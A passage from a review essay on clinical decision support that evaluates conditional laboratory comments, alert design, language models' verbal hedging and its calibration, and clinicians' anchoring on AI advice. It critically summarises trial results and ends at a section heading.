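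The safety results are too limited to be reassuring. Two patients in the modified group died and none in the standard group, though the researchers judged that neither death was related to the report. They counted 15 adverse events with the modified report and 11 with the standard one (P = 0.43). With one untreated infection among 19, the true rate could be as high as about 26%. Rehan and colleagues accept that they cannot call the modified report safe in these facilities.

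The group randomised 100 cultures from hospital patients with catheters in a separate trial, *Modified reporting of positive urine cultures to reduce inappropriate antibiotic treatment* (2021). Rehan and colleagues report that treatment improved there too. Hospital doctors may therefore be more responsive to this kind of report, perhaps because they hold different beliefs or can examine the patient more easily.

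### Keeping the details on the report

Belk and colleagues come closer to testing the text alone, because their laboratory added a comment and withheld nothing. They studied cultures with fewer than 100,000 bacterial colonies per millilitre at a 971-bed hospital in Alabama. The comment began with the condition, "Assess for urinary tract infection symptoms", and then stated firmly that antibiotics are not recommended without symptoms, apart from the usual exceptions for pregnancy and urological procedures.

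The researchers compared 104 patients admitted before the change with 100 admitted after it. The share still on antibiotics after 72 hours fell from 55% to 38%, and the share sent home with a prescription fell from 34% to 20%. The share who started antibiotics at all fell only from 63% to 54%, which could be chance. Belk and colleagues suggest that some doctors had already prescribed antibiotics because of abnormal urine tests, so the culture and its comment arrived too late to affect that decision.

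The researchers say their effect was smaller than in the trials that withheld results because there was no extra step. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their patients and outcomes. The hospital had offered staff an online presentation about asymptomatic bacteriuria before it introduced the comment, so the presentation may account for some of the effect. The study also excluded anyone with symptoms, so it can show that doctors treated fewer patients who didn't need antibiotics, but not whether the comment discouraged them from treating patients who did.

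The opposite change is to withhold the details without stating a condition. Gabay, Cherki and colleagues (2022), in *The Safety and Impact of Raising the Urine Culture Reporting Threshold*, describe an Israeli hospital that reported smaller amounts of bacteria simply as "low growth" and gave the details on request. Together, these studies cover every combination of text and withholding:

| | Details on the report | Details only on request |
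|---|---|---|
| No condition in the text | Standard reports | Gabay and colleagues |
| Condition in the text | Belk and colleagues | Leis, Daley and Rehan, each with colleagues |

Comparing the cells is unreliable because the studies took place in different settings and measured different things. A trial that randomly assigned all four kinds of report in one hospital could measure the separate effects of the wording and the missing details.

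Conditional comments have also worked for other organisms. Noyes, in *Gentle "nudging" helps to improve antimicrobial stewardship*, summarises a before-and-after study by Schartz and colleagues of urine cultures that grew the yeast *Candida*. The laboratory's comment advised against treating patients without symptoms unless they had risk factors for severe illness or were due to have a urological procedure. Antifungal prescriptions for patients without symptoms fell significantly, even though doctors had to check for two exceptions as well as for symptoms.

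### When the laboratory answers the question itself

Doctors often start patients with suspected pneumonia on powerful antibiotics aimed at MRSA (a drug-resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. If a sample from the airways grows neither, doctors can often stop these drugs or switch to narrower ones. The laboratory's result already shows whether that condition is met.

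Before May 2016, laboratories in a four-hospital system in Detroit reported respiratory samples containing only normal airway bacteria as "commensal respiratory flora". Doctors had to infer that two dangerous species, *S. aureus* and *P. aeruginosa*, were absent. The laboratories then changed the wording to "commensal respiratory flora only: No *S. aureus*/MRSA or *P. aeruginosa*". *Microbiology Comment Nudge Improves Pneumonia Prescribing* (Musgrove, Kenney and colleagues, 2018) compared 210 patients treated before or after the change, in the same six months of the year. Doctors stopped or narrowed the antibiotics for 39% of patients before the change and 73% after it. Acute kidney injury, a possible side effect of such drugs, fell from 31% to 14%. Deaths fell from 30% to 18%, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.052).

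The new text contains no hedge or condition and is more definite than the old one, yet doctors gave less treatment after reading it. *Antimicrobial Stewardship Techniques for Critically Ill Patients with Pneumonia*, a review, points out that the information had not changed and suggests that the more specific reassurance gave doctors the confidence to stop. Definite wording can therefore reduce unnecessary treatment too. If doctors overtreat because they are unsure, a clear negative statement may work better than softer wording.

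Software that can look up a fact could do the same. For the woman with the new hip, it could print "Wells score at least 3 (heart rate 112, surgery ten days ago). Add 3 if embolism is more likely than the alternatives." The doctor would then only have to judge how likely embolism is, and she could no longer overlook the points already in the record.

The size of the Detroit effect is less certain than its direction. The study had no group that kept the old report during the second period, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed. Kaur, Hutton and colleagues (2022) report in *The long-term sustainability of a respiratory culture nudge* that the hospitals had also taught prescribers and pharmacists in person and handed out leaflets.

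Kaur and colleagues also studied patients admitted to one Detroit hospital two years after the first group to receive the new report, when the teaching had stopped. Doctors stopped or narrowed at least one of the drugs for 86% of these patients, compared with 73% of the earlier group. Some of this further rise may come from a 2018 programme in which pharmacists used nasal swabs to identify patients who did not need MRSA drugs. The rate for *Pseudomonas* drugs, which the programme did not target, changed little. It did not fall, which suggests that the comment keeps working without repeated teaching.

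The same health system later added a comment to reports on two other bacteria that cause chest infections. The comment interpreted a test for an enzyme that destroys some antibiotics. In *Respiratory culture nudge improves antibiotic prescribing for Moraxella catarrhalis and Haemophilus influenzae*, Arena, Kenney and colleagues (2023) found that the odds of a suitable switch to narrower antibiotics were about five times as high after the comment was added. This was another before-and-after comparison in the same hospitals, so it has similar weaknesses.

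### Telling doctors how common a finding is

Scans of the lower back often show worn or bulging discs, even in people without back pain. A doctor who knows how common these findings are might be slower to blame them for a patient's pain and to order further tests or treatment. Jarvik, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Including Benchmark Prevalence Data of Common Imaging Findings*, tested this in a trial called LIRE. They added a passage to spine imaging reports that gave the prevalence of common findings in people without back pain, matched to the patient's age and the type of scan, and left doctors to decide how it applied to the patient.

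The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts with the ordinary reports and switches to the new ones on a randomly assigned date. Ninety-eight primary care clinics in four American health systems each made the switch on one of five dates between April 2014 and April 2016. The analysis covered 238,886 patients. The main outcome was how much spine-related care each patient received over the next year, measured in relative value units, a standard scale for comparing physician services.

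The passage made almost no difference. Median use was 3.53 units with it and 3.56 without, a reduction of 0.7% (95% confidence interval from a 2.9% reduction to a 1.5% increase). The trial had an 89% chance of detecting a 5% reduction, so it probably did not miss a substantial effect.

The share of patients prescribed opioids by the participating clinicians fell slightly, from 37.0% to 36.2% (P = 0.04). When Jarvik and colleagues included prescriptions from other clinicians, the rates were 47.5% and 47.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. Opioid prescribing was also falling across the country at the time, and the researchers acknowledge that their adjustments may not have fully removed the effect of that trend. The rate of emergency visits was 11.1% with the passage and 11.3% without it, and there was no sign of extra deaths. These results support the safety of the passage, although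 it hardly changed treatment and so had little opportunity to cause harm.

Patients who had a CT scan received 29% less spine-related care when their reports included the passage. But this group had only 943 patients, 0.4% of the total, and no such effect appeared among patients who had X-rays or MRI scans, which were far more common. Relying on this result without a second trial would be unwise.

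### Why the spine reports changed so little

The Detroit comment addressed a decision the doctor already faced, whether to continue two particular drugs. The spine passage was not tied to any one decision, and its effect was measured by combining a year of visits, scans, injections and operations, many of which would have depended on how much pain the patient was in. To act on the passage, the doctor had to infer the likely cause of the patient's pain from a percentage among healthy people, and then decide which treatment the patient might do without. The urine texts left less to work out because they stated both the question (does this patient have an infection?) and what to do about it.

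Differences in study quality may also explain part of the contrast. Small observational studies had linked similar spine passages to fewer tests and treatments, but the much larger randomised trial by Jarvik and colleagues did not confirm this. The Detroit and Alabama studies are also observational, so a randomised trial might find smaller effects. Daley and colleagues did randomise their reports. The evidence is therefore stronger for conditional text that withholds the details than for conditional text on its own.

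*Application of Nudges to Design Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Trinkley, Maestas Duran and colleagues, 2025) ranks nudges on a five-step scale of how strongly they influence behaviour, from simply providing information (the weakest) to preselecting an option (the strongest). This general ranking fits the spine result, but the paper is a guide for designers and did not test the ranking in a trial. The Detroit comment also only provided information, which is a reason not to apply the ranking too strictly.

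### Wording and interruptions in electronic alerts

Alerts in electronic records are easier to test than printed reports, because a hospital can randomise two versions and have results within weeks. *Optimizing Provider Decision-Making with Clinical Decision Support Tools and Behavioral Nudges*, by Lu, Tsuruo and colleagues, describes several such tests at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system.

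One test varied the wording and images of an alert that encouraged clinicians to prescribe treatment to help patients stop smoking. The three versions appealed to money, scientific evidence or the institution's priorities. Prescribing rose from 21% to 25% of encounters with the institutional version. It stayed level at 27% with the financial version and 21% with the scientific version. Lu and colleagues conclude that only the institutional message changed behaviour.

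However, if each version had about as many encounters before the change as after it, the improvement with the institutional message does not differ significantly from the lack of change with either alternative (z ≈ 1.6). Clinicians also prescribed more often with the financial message than with the institutional one, both before and after the change. The test shows that wording can be tried out quickly in routine care, but it provides little evidence about hedges or conditions because all three versions recommended the same action.

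Changing how alerts behaved had clearer effects. Clinicians dismissed one flu vaccine alert over 99% of the time. Lu and colleagues removed the dismiss button, so that clinicians had to choose "order" or "do not order". Alerts fell from 23.5 to 8.4 per patient per day, but vaccination compliance also fell, from 90.8% to 87.7%. Some clinicians may have chosen "do not order" just to get past the screen.

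A second test of the flu alert used a version that interrupted less often. It appeared once after admission and then only after someone had ordered the patient's discharge. Total alerts fell from 5.8 to 1.6 per patient, and the vaccination rate fell from 11.0% to 8.9%. The older version therefore needed about 200 extra alerts for each extra vaccination. Lu and colleagues judged that the extra vaccinations were not worth the extra alerts, which is reasonable for a flu vaccine but would be harder to defend if the alerts prevented missed embolisms.

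In a third test, the hospital sent an alert about preventing blood clots only to the patient's attending physician and first contact, instead of to everyone who opened the record. Alerts fell from 1.4 to 0.8 per encounter, and 81% of patients received timely preventive treatment either way.

These tests compared more interruption with less. They did not compare an interrupting alert with the same advice displayed passively at the side of the screen, so they cannot show whether interruption itself makes clinicians follow advice. Trinkley and colleagues class a pop-up as a way of drawing attention, which they place only second from the bottom of their scale. An interruption makes a doctor more likely to see the "if" in conditional advice, but if she meets the alert for the twentieth time that day, she may click without reading it.

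A designer can avoid some of this by using the condition to decide when the alert appears. If software can determine from the record that a patient has had no surgery and has a normal heart rate, it doesn't need to interrupt her doctor with advice that applies only to patients with both risk factors. The text then needs to mention only the facts that the software can't check.

Larger trials often make it hard to isolate the effect of a prompt. *Stewardship prompts to improve antibiotic selection for UTI*, a randomised trial, evaluated its prompts as part of a bundle that also included education and feedback. A hospital can use the result to judge whether the bundle works, but not to choose the wording of a prompt.

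### Comparing "consider X if Y" with a definite instruction

None of these trials compares "consider X if Y" with a definite version of the same diagnostic advice. The urine reports contain a condition, but the researchers compared them with plain laboratory results, which include no advice to treat. The new Detroit comment is definite, and the spine passage is descriptive.

Test reports for *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea, are a closer comparison. When a genetic test finds the bacterium but a test for its toxin is negative, the patient often carries it harmlessly and needs no treatment. *Changing Results to Change Results* (2020) evaluated replacing a report that gave both results with treatment recommendations with one that suggested clinicians consider colonisation (harmless carriage) or early infection. In the new report, "consider" introduces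 two possible explanations rather than an action, and no "if" follows it. The change also removed the treatment recommendations, so the study cannot isolate the effect of softer wording.

A direct trial could randomly assign doctors to read "Order CT pulmonary angiography", "Consider CT pulmonary angiography" or "Consider CT pulmonary angiography if the Wells score is above 4". Comparing the last two would isolate the condition. The trial would need patients for whom the condition holds and patients for whom it fails, both with and without an embolism:

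| | Score above 4 | Score 4 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Embolism present | The condition should make little difference | The condition may cost the patient a scan she needs |
| No embolism | The condition gives no protection, and may make the doctor surer of a wrong suggestion | The condition should prevent a needless scan |

If the condition works by prompting a check, it should reduce scans mainly among patients in the right-hand column. If it only makes the advice sound weaker, scans should fall about equally in both columns. The benefit also depends on whether doctors order a D-dimer test when the score is low.

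## Expressions of uncertainty by language models

The laboratory comments and alerts in hospital trials used fixed text that staff wrote in advance, whereas a language model composes new text for every question. It may write "possible pulmonary embolism" for one patient and "most likely a pulmonary embolism" for the next, even though no designer has defined the difference. How useful these hedges are depends on whether they appear mainly where the model is wrong and whether readers act differently when they see them. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately.

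### Why it matters which answers carry a hedge

In the same invented example, a language model now gives the 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Doctors in this example accept 90% of unhedged answers and 50% of hedged ones, and have no other way of telling which are right.

| Answers that carry a hedge | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 |
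| Half of the right and half of the wrong | 56 | 14 |
| All of the wrong and none of the right | 72 | 10 |
| 10 of the right and 15 of the wrong | 68 | 12 |

Spreading hedges evenly across right and wrong answers has the same result as hedging every output in the earlier example. If doctors reacted more strongly to hedges, they would accept even fewer answers of both kinds. If only the wrong answers are hedged, overreliance falls and doctors still accept as many right answers as before. The last row shows what a good but imperfect model might achieve.

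Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this benefit. A model that attached "about 80% likely" to all 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated, since 80 of them are right, but the phrase would not help anyone find the 20 errors. The wording also has to differ between right and wrong answers. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when hedges are equally common in right and wrong answers, 1 when all the wrong answers and none of the right ones are hedged, and 0.81 in the last row of the table.

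The table assumes that doctors react only to the hedge. If a hedge also makes them look for evidence, hedges spread evenly across right and wrong answers could still help, because the evidence would favour the right answers.

### Whether the hedges track errors

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hedges predict its mistakes when the words are read with their ordinary human meaning. They collected numerical values for 115 phrases from psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. For example, "impossible" was 0, "toss-up" was 0.5 and "definite" was 0.99. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases when answering questions in mathematics, science and medicine.

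The hedges predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, DeepSeek's hedges predicted errors about as well as two standard statistical measures of uncertainty, but in other combinations the hedges often did worse than such measures.

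One reason is that models use hedges differently from people. For example, they often write "possible" when they are more certain than a person using the word would be. Duan and colleagues therefore estimated new values for the hedges from how often each model was right when it used them. With these values, the hedges predicted errors better than other measures that need only one answer from the model, and about as well as measures that need several. Software could use the new values to decide which answers to flag, but they don't help a doctor who reads "possible" and gives it its ordinary meaning.

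A doctor might learn what a particular model's "possible" is worth, but only if the word keeps its value from one kind of question to the next. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question K more times:

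confidence = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict the sentence) / K

If 3 of 10 new answers contradict "This is probably an embolism", the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.7. The value of "probably" for that model and set of questions is the average confidence over all sentences that contain the word.

For GPT-5, a phrase's value differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on average when the questions came from the same set, and by 0.26 when they came from a different one. A doctor who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicated in GPT-5's answers about chest pain could therefore be badly misled by the same word in its answers about drug doses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its phrases barely differed in value. The standard deviation of these values was only 8% of their average, so a reader would learn little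 from whether it wrote "possibly" or "very likely".

Most of the models ranked phrases fairly consistently across question sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, it may be safer to consider whether a sentence is hedged and ignore which hedge it uses.

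An important limit of their confidence measure is that a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis eleven times gets a confidence of 1, so an unhedged answer would count as faithful. The experiment shows how consistently models use their words, and only indirectly whether their wording indicates likely mistakes.

### Putting a known risk into words

Some clinical systems may use a language model only to explain a risk that other software has calculated. The model then only has to choose words that fit the calculated risk, without estimating how reliable its own knowledge is.

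Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models prompts that each contained 100 simulated risk estimates for one event, such as cancer or a severe drug reaction. For each prompt, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The researchers varied the most likely risk from 5% to 95% and how tightly the estimates clustered around it.

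The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prompt again, but their phrases often did not match the order of the numbers they described. For example, calling a 35% risk "likely" and a 45% risk "unlikely" would count as a violation. The models performed clearly worse on certainty than on likelihood. Changing the context, say from cancer to restaurant recommendations, could also change the scores. Giving the models the summary figures, so they didn't have to calculate them, made them less sensitive to context but did not fix the poor ordering.

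The result for certainty probably makes the models look worse than they are. When the most likely risk was 50%, the standard deviation of the simulated estimates ranged from under 2 percentage points in the most certain condition to about 7 in the least certain. A sensible person might call all of these predictions "highly certain", but models lost marks for leaving phrases unused. Most of the nine models were also small, although they included GPT-5.4, a large commercial model. The poor ordering for likelihood is harder to excuse. A designer can avoid it with a fixed rule, such as printing "unlikely" for every risk between 10% and 33%, or by showing the risk as a number.

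### When clinical information is missing

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models become less certain when the patient's history is incomplete, as a good clinician does. It used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. The models reported their confidence as a number, so the results apply to hedged wording only if a model's wording matches its numbers.

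One experiment added warnings to the questions, ranging from "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to a statement that the information might not support a fully certain diagnosis. Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 answered between 82% and 84% of questions correctly whatever the warning, and its stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were less well calibrated.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret steady confidence under these warnings as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information from the questions. If a model is still right 83% of the time, it should still be about 83% confident, and lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse. A fairer test would delete a decisive fact, such as the patient's recent surgery, and check whether confidence falls with accuracy.

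In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Models differed widely in how often they chose it, and some kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. This is more worrying, since a doctor can also ask a question whose answer the model has not considered. But the case description still contained everything needed for a diagnosis, so the accurate reply would have been "None of these". A model might have avoided "insufficient information" because it was false.

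These tests show that hedges can contain information about errors, but its quality varies with the model and the subject, and later models may do better or worse. A hospital can check its own system without recruiting doctors by running the software on past cases with settled diagnoses, then counting the shares of right and wrong answers that carry a hedge. If the two shares are similar, the hedges are spread as in the second row of the invented table.

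### How lay readers respond to "I'm not sure"

People notice verbal signs of confidence. In a trivia experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Every published figure is a multiple of 4%, so there were probably only about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases could therefore be due to chance, but the overall range is far too wide for that.

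*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test with medical questions. In September 2023, 404 American crowdworkers answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions. Some saw no AI answers, and the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. All participants could search the web.

One group saw all the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. The first-person version replaced "Yes" or "No" with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the impersonal version used a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text stayed the same.

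| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with plain answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because participants agreed less often with wrong answers, although they still accepted many of them. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

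This seems to contradict the invented table, because accuracy rose even though the hedges were unrelated to which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, and those results fit the table much better. First-person hedges lowered agreement from 79.5% to 73.4%, but accuracy was 73.6% on the unhedged answers and 75.7% on the hedged ones. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while accuracy went from 69.4% to 70.3%. Neither change in accuracy was significant. When a system is right half the time, people who trust it less across the board lose about as many right answers as they gain.

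People who saw first-person hedges seem to have done better on all the questions, including those with unhedged answers. Seeing some hedges may have made them warier of the whole system, though a chance difference between the groups could also have contributed. They reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, so the hedges prompted some checking.

Hedging also only brought accuracy back to about the level of people without AI, who used a web search for 92.9% of their answers. People should largely ignore a system that is wrong half the time. With software as accurate as CORA, the dermatology system, the same general wariness would lose many more right answers than it saved.

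The study is weak evidence that designers should begin hedges with "I". First-person and impersonal hedges did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, and the only clear difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system. Compared with unhedged answers, the impersonal hedges, rather than the first-person ones, significantly reduced agreement.

### Marking the whole answer, a step or a word

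A hedge at the start of an answer applies to all of it, although a model's confidence may be high for the diagnosis and low for the dose. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely works better. The study recruited 192 Americans with university degrees, experience with language models and no medical job, and assigned 48 to each of four displays. Everyone answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong.

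One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The last group saw red shading on the words the model was less likely to generate. None of these displays was a verbal hedge, so the study is more relevant to where to place a warning than to how to word it.

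| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. They may have assumed that someone had verified the unshaded words, but the shading reflects how predictable a word was, not whether the claim is true. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

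Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made people less likely to check outside sources. They clicked on a source link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2%. They agreed with the AI no more often and were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information.

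The diagram differed from the bar in precision, but it also set out arguments on both sides, as an explanation would. A list of arguments without percentages might have discouraged checking just as much. The researchers also estimated uncertainty differently for each display, reasoning that real systems would do so. The experiment therefore compares three realistic designs and cannot show that precision itself caused the differences.

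None of the displays improved accuracy, and in every group people accepted about half of the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately left the model's uncertainty estimates uncorrected. Such estimates are often overconfident, and better ones might have helped. Many participants also distrusted language models from the start and checked answers without being prompted, so a warning could add less than it might have in 2023. One participant who reported verifying everything carefully still got only half the questions right.

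The finding about reasoning steps matters for clinical software that shows its reasoning. Next to "Possible pulmonary embolism", it might list "recent surgery (95% certain)" and "no other explanation for the fast heart rate (60% certain)". A doctor could take the 60% as a reason to look for pneumonia, or she could assume the software had already accounted for other explanations and order the scan without examining the patient's chest.

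### The same hedge in two languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. With each question, they saw the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", but not the answer, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up.

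The same readers relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so a reader has less reason to take them as a sign of doubt.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed these habits when the researchers prompted it to express its certainty. It used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. The extra hedges did not make Japanese readers safer overall. Readers relied on 78.9% of strongly worded replies in Japanese and 66.3% in English, and such replies were wrong 14.9% and 11.3% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that a reader relies on a strongly worded wrong answer:

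Japanese: 0.789 × 0.149 ≈ 11.7%

English: 0.663 × 0.113 ≈ 7.5%

The error rates come from a general knowledge test and the reliance rates from the geography questions, so multiplying them gives only rough estimates. Because the experiment hid the answers, the estimates also rest on the assumption that people rely equally on right and wrong ones. A doctor who sees "pulmonary embolism", however, can compare it with the patient. Still, a hospital that translates its software would have to test the hedges again with doctors who work in the new language.

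Rathi and colleagues also note that language models rarely express certainty or doubt unless prompted, and that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. A doctor may therefore take an unhedged answer as confident when the designer never prompted the model to express doubt.

### What carries over to clinicians

The participants in these experiments were lay people answering medical questions whose answers the researchers expected them not to know. Physicians can check the model's answer against their own knowledge, but they have less time to search. Their training does not make them immune to wrong advice, as the physicians who used CORA showed, and physicians also assign different probabilities to words such as "possible".

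*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of reader. The study varied how an AI system explained its diagnosis, but not its hedging. Participants saw the system's prediction with either its confidence level, a heat map of the image, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

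The 623 lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones. When the prediction was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with a written explanation and by 8.6 with the prediction and confidence level alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 and 14.6 points. Written explanations therefore raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong, so they helped on balance if the system was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5/11.3). They were particularly persuasive, compared with heat maps and similar images, when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

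The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task because they had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction with a confidence level helped them most. Xu and colleagues report that the doctors resisted wrong advice even when it came with a written explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's institute, Columbia DBMI, describes the persuasive effect as decreasing sharply with clinical training, but not disappearing.

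However, the doctors had very few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, for a total of roughly 380. If they would have been right on 11.5% of those cases without help, wrong advice could have changed only about 44 correct answers, or 11 for each type of display. That is too few to show that doctors resist persuasive text. Xu and colleagues also warn that the two studies are not directly comparable. They gave the same task to 320 medical students as well, but the students presumably had even fewer correct answers that wrong advice could change.

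*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. A hedge may therefore have little effect if a long, fluent argument for the diagnosis follows it.

None of the studies discussed here varied the hedges in language model output shown to physicians, so the effect on physicians is unknown. The results from lay readers give only a reason to expect that hedges will lower physicians' agreement somewhat.

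A trial with physicians could give every group the same answers from one model and vary only the hedges. The first group would see no hedges, the second would see the model's own hedges, and the third would see the same number of hedges on randomly chosen answers. Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of hedged wording itself, including any general wariness of the kind Kim and colleagues may have produced. Comparing the second and third would show how much physicians benefit when the model hedges wrong answers more often than right ones.

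## Asking for the clinician's own judgement before or alongside the advice

Even if a language model hedged only its wrong answers, those answers would still name a diagnosis, and a doctor who reads "possible pulmonary embolism" may anchor on it.

Suppose a clinician would put the risk of pulmonary embolism at 20% on her own, and orders a scan at 30% or more. If the software displays "pulmonary embolism", her estimate rises to 50%. If it displays "possible pulmonary embolism", her estimate rises to only 40%, but she still orders the scan. If she had written down 20% before seeing the output, she would know that the software had changed her mind, and could check what information it had used that she had missed.

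A doctor's own first answer can also become an anchor. If she has typed "pneumonia", she may defend it against a correct suggestion of embolism. Asking for her answer first should raise RSR, because she keeps more of her right answers, and may lower RAIR, because she corrects fewer of her wrong ones, just as a hedge would. Answering first also takes effort, which can itself change behaviour. In the urine-culture trials, the need to phone the laboratory may have mattered as much as the conditional text.

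### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if radiologists answer before seeing an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each X-ray. The AI gave a percentage for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

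When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Radiologists who saw flags from the start reported 20% of findings rated just below the 60% threshold for a flag and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. Among those who answered first, the rise was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They made nearly all their decisions before any flag appeared, so their rise mostly reflects real differences between the findings. The other 13 or so points of the 28-point rise can be attributed to the flag itself.

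To study wrong advice, Fogliato and colleagues used the findings on which they expected experts to agree most:

| | Saw the AI at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Reported an absent finding that the AI had flagged | 41% | 36% |
| Missed a finding that the AI had also missed | 27% | 25% |

Radiologists made fewer commission errors and slightly fewer omission errors when they answered first, but with so few radiologists, differences of this size could easily be chance. Even if the differences are real, they favour showing the AI's advice immediately. The AI was right on 94% of all findings. At that rate, answering first would gain about 0.2 correct decisions per 100 where the AI was wrong (0.06 × 4) and lose about 1.9 where it was right (0.94 × 2).

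The radiologists who answered first avoided some of the AI's mistakes, but they did so by ignoring nearly all of its advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Even if every change had been an improvement, the AI would have raised their accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

The extra step did not measurably slow them down. The two groups' median times per X-ray differed by 13 seconds, and their average times were almost equal, at about 190 seconds. But those who answered first liked the AI less. They called it useful for 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated its help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2.

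Answering before seeing the AI's advice made little difference for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the advice at once and 65% when they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues compared critical and other findings only after seeing their main results, but the difference suggests that people anchor less on advice about dangerous conditions, perhaps because they examine those more carefully anyway.

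### Seventy physicians and an AI colleague

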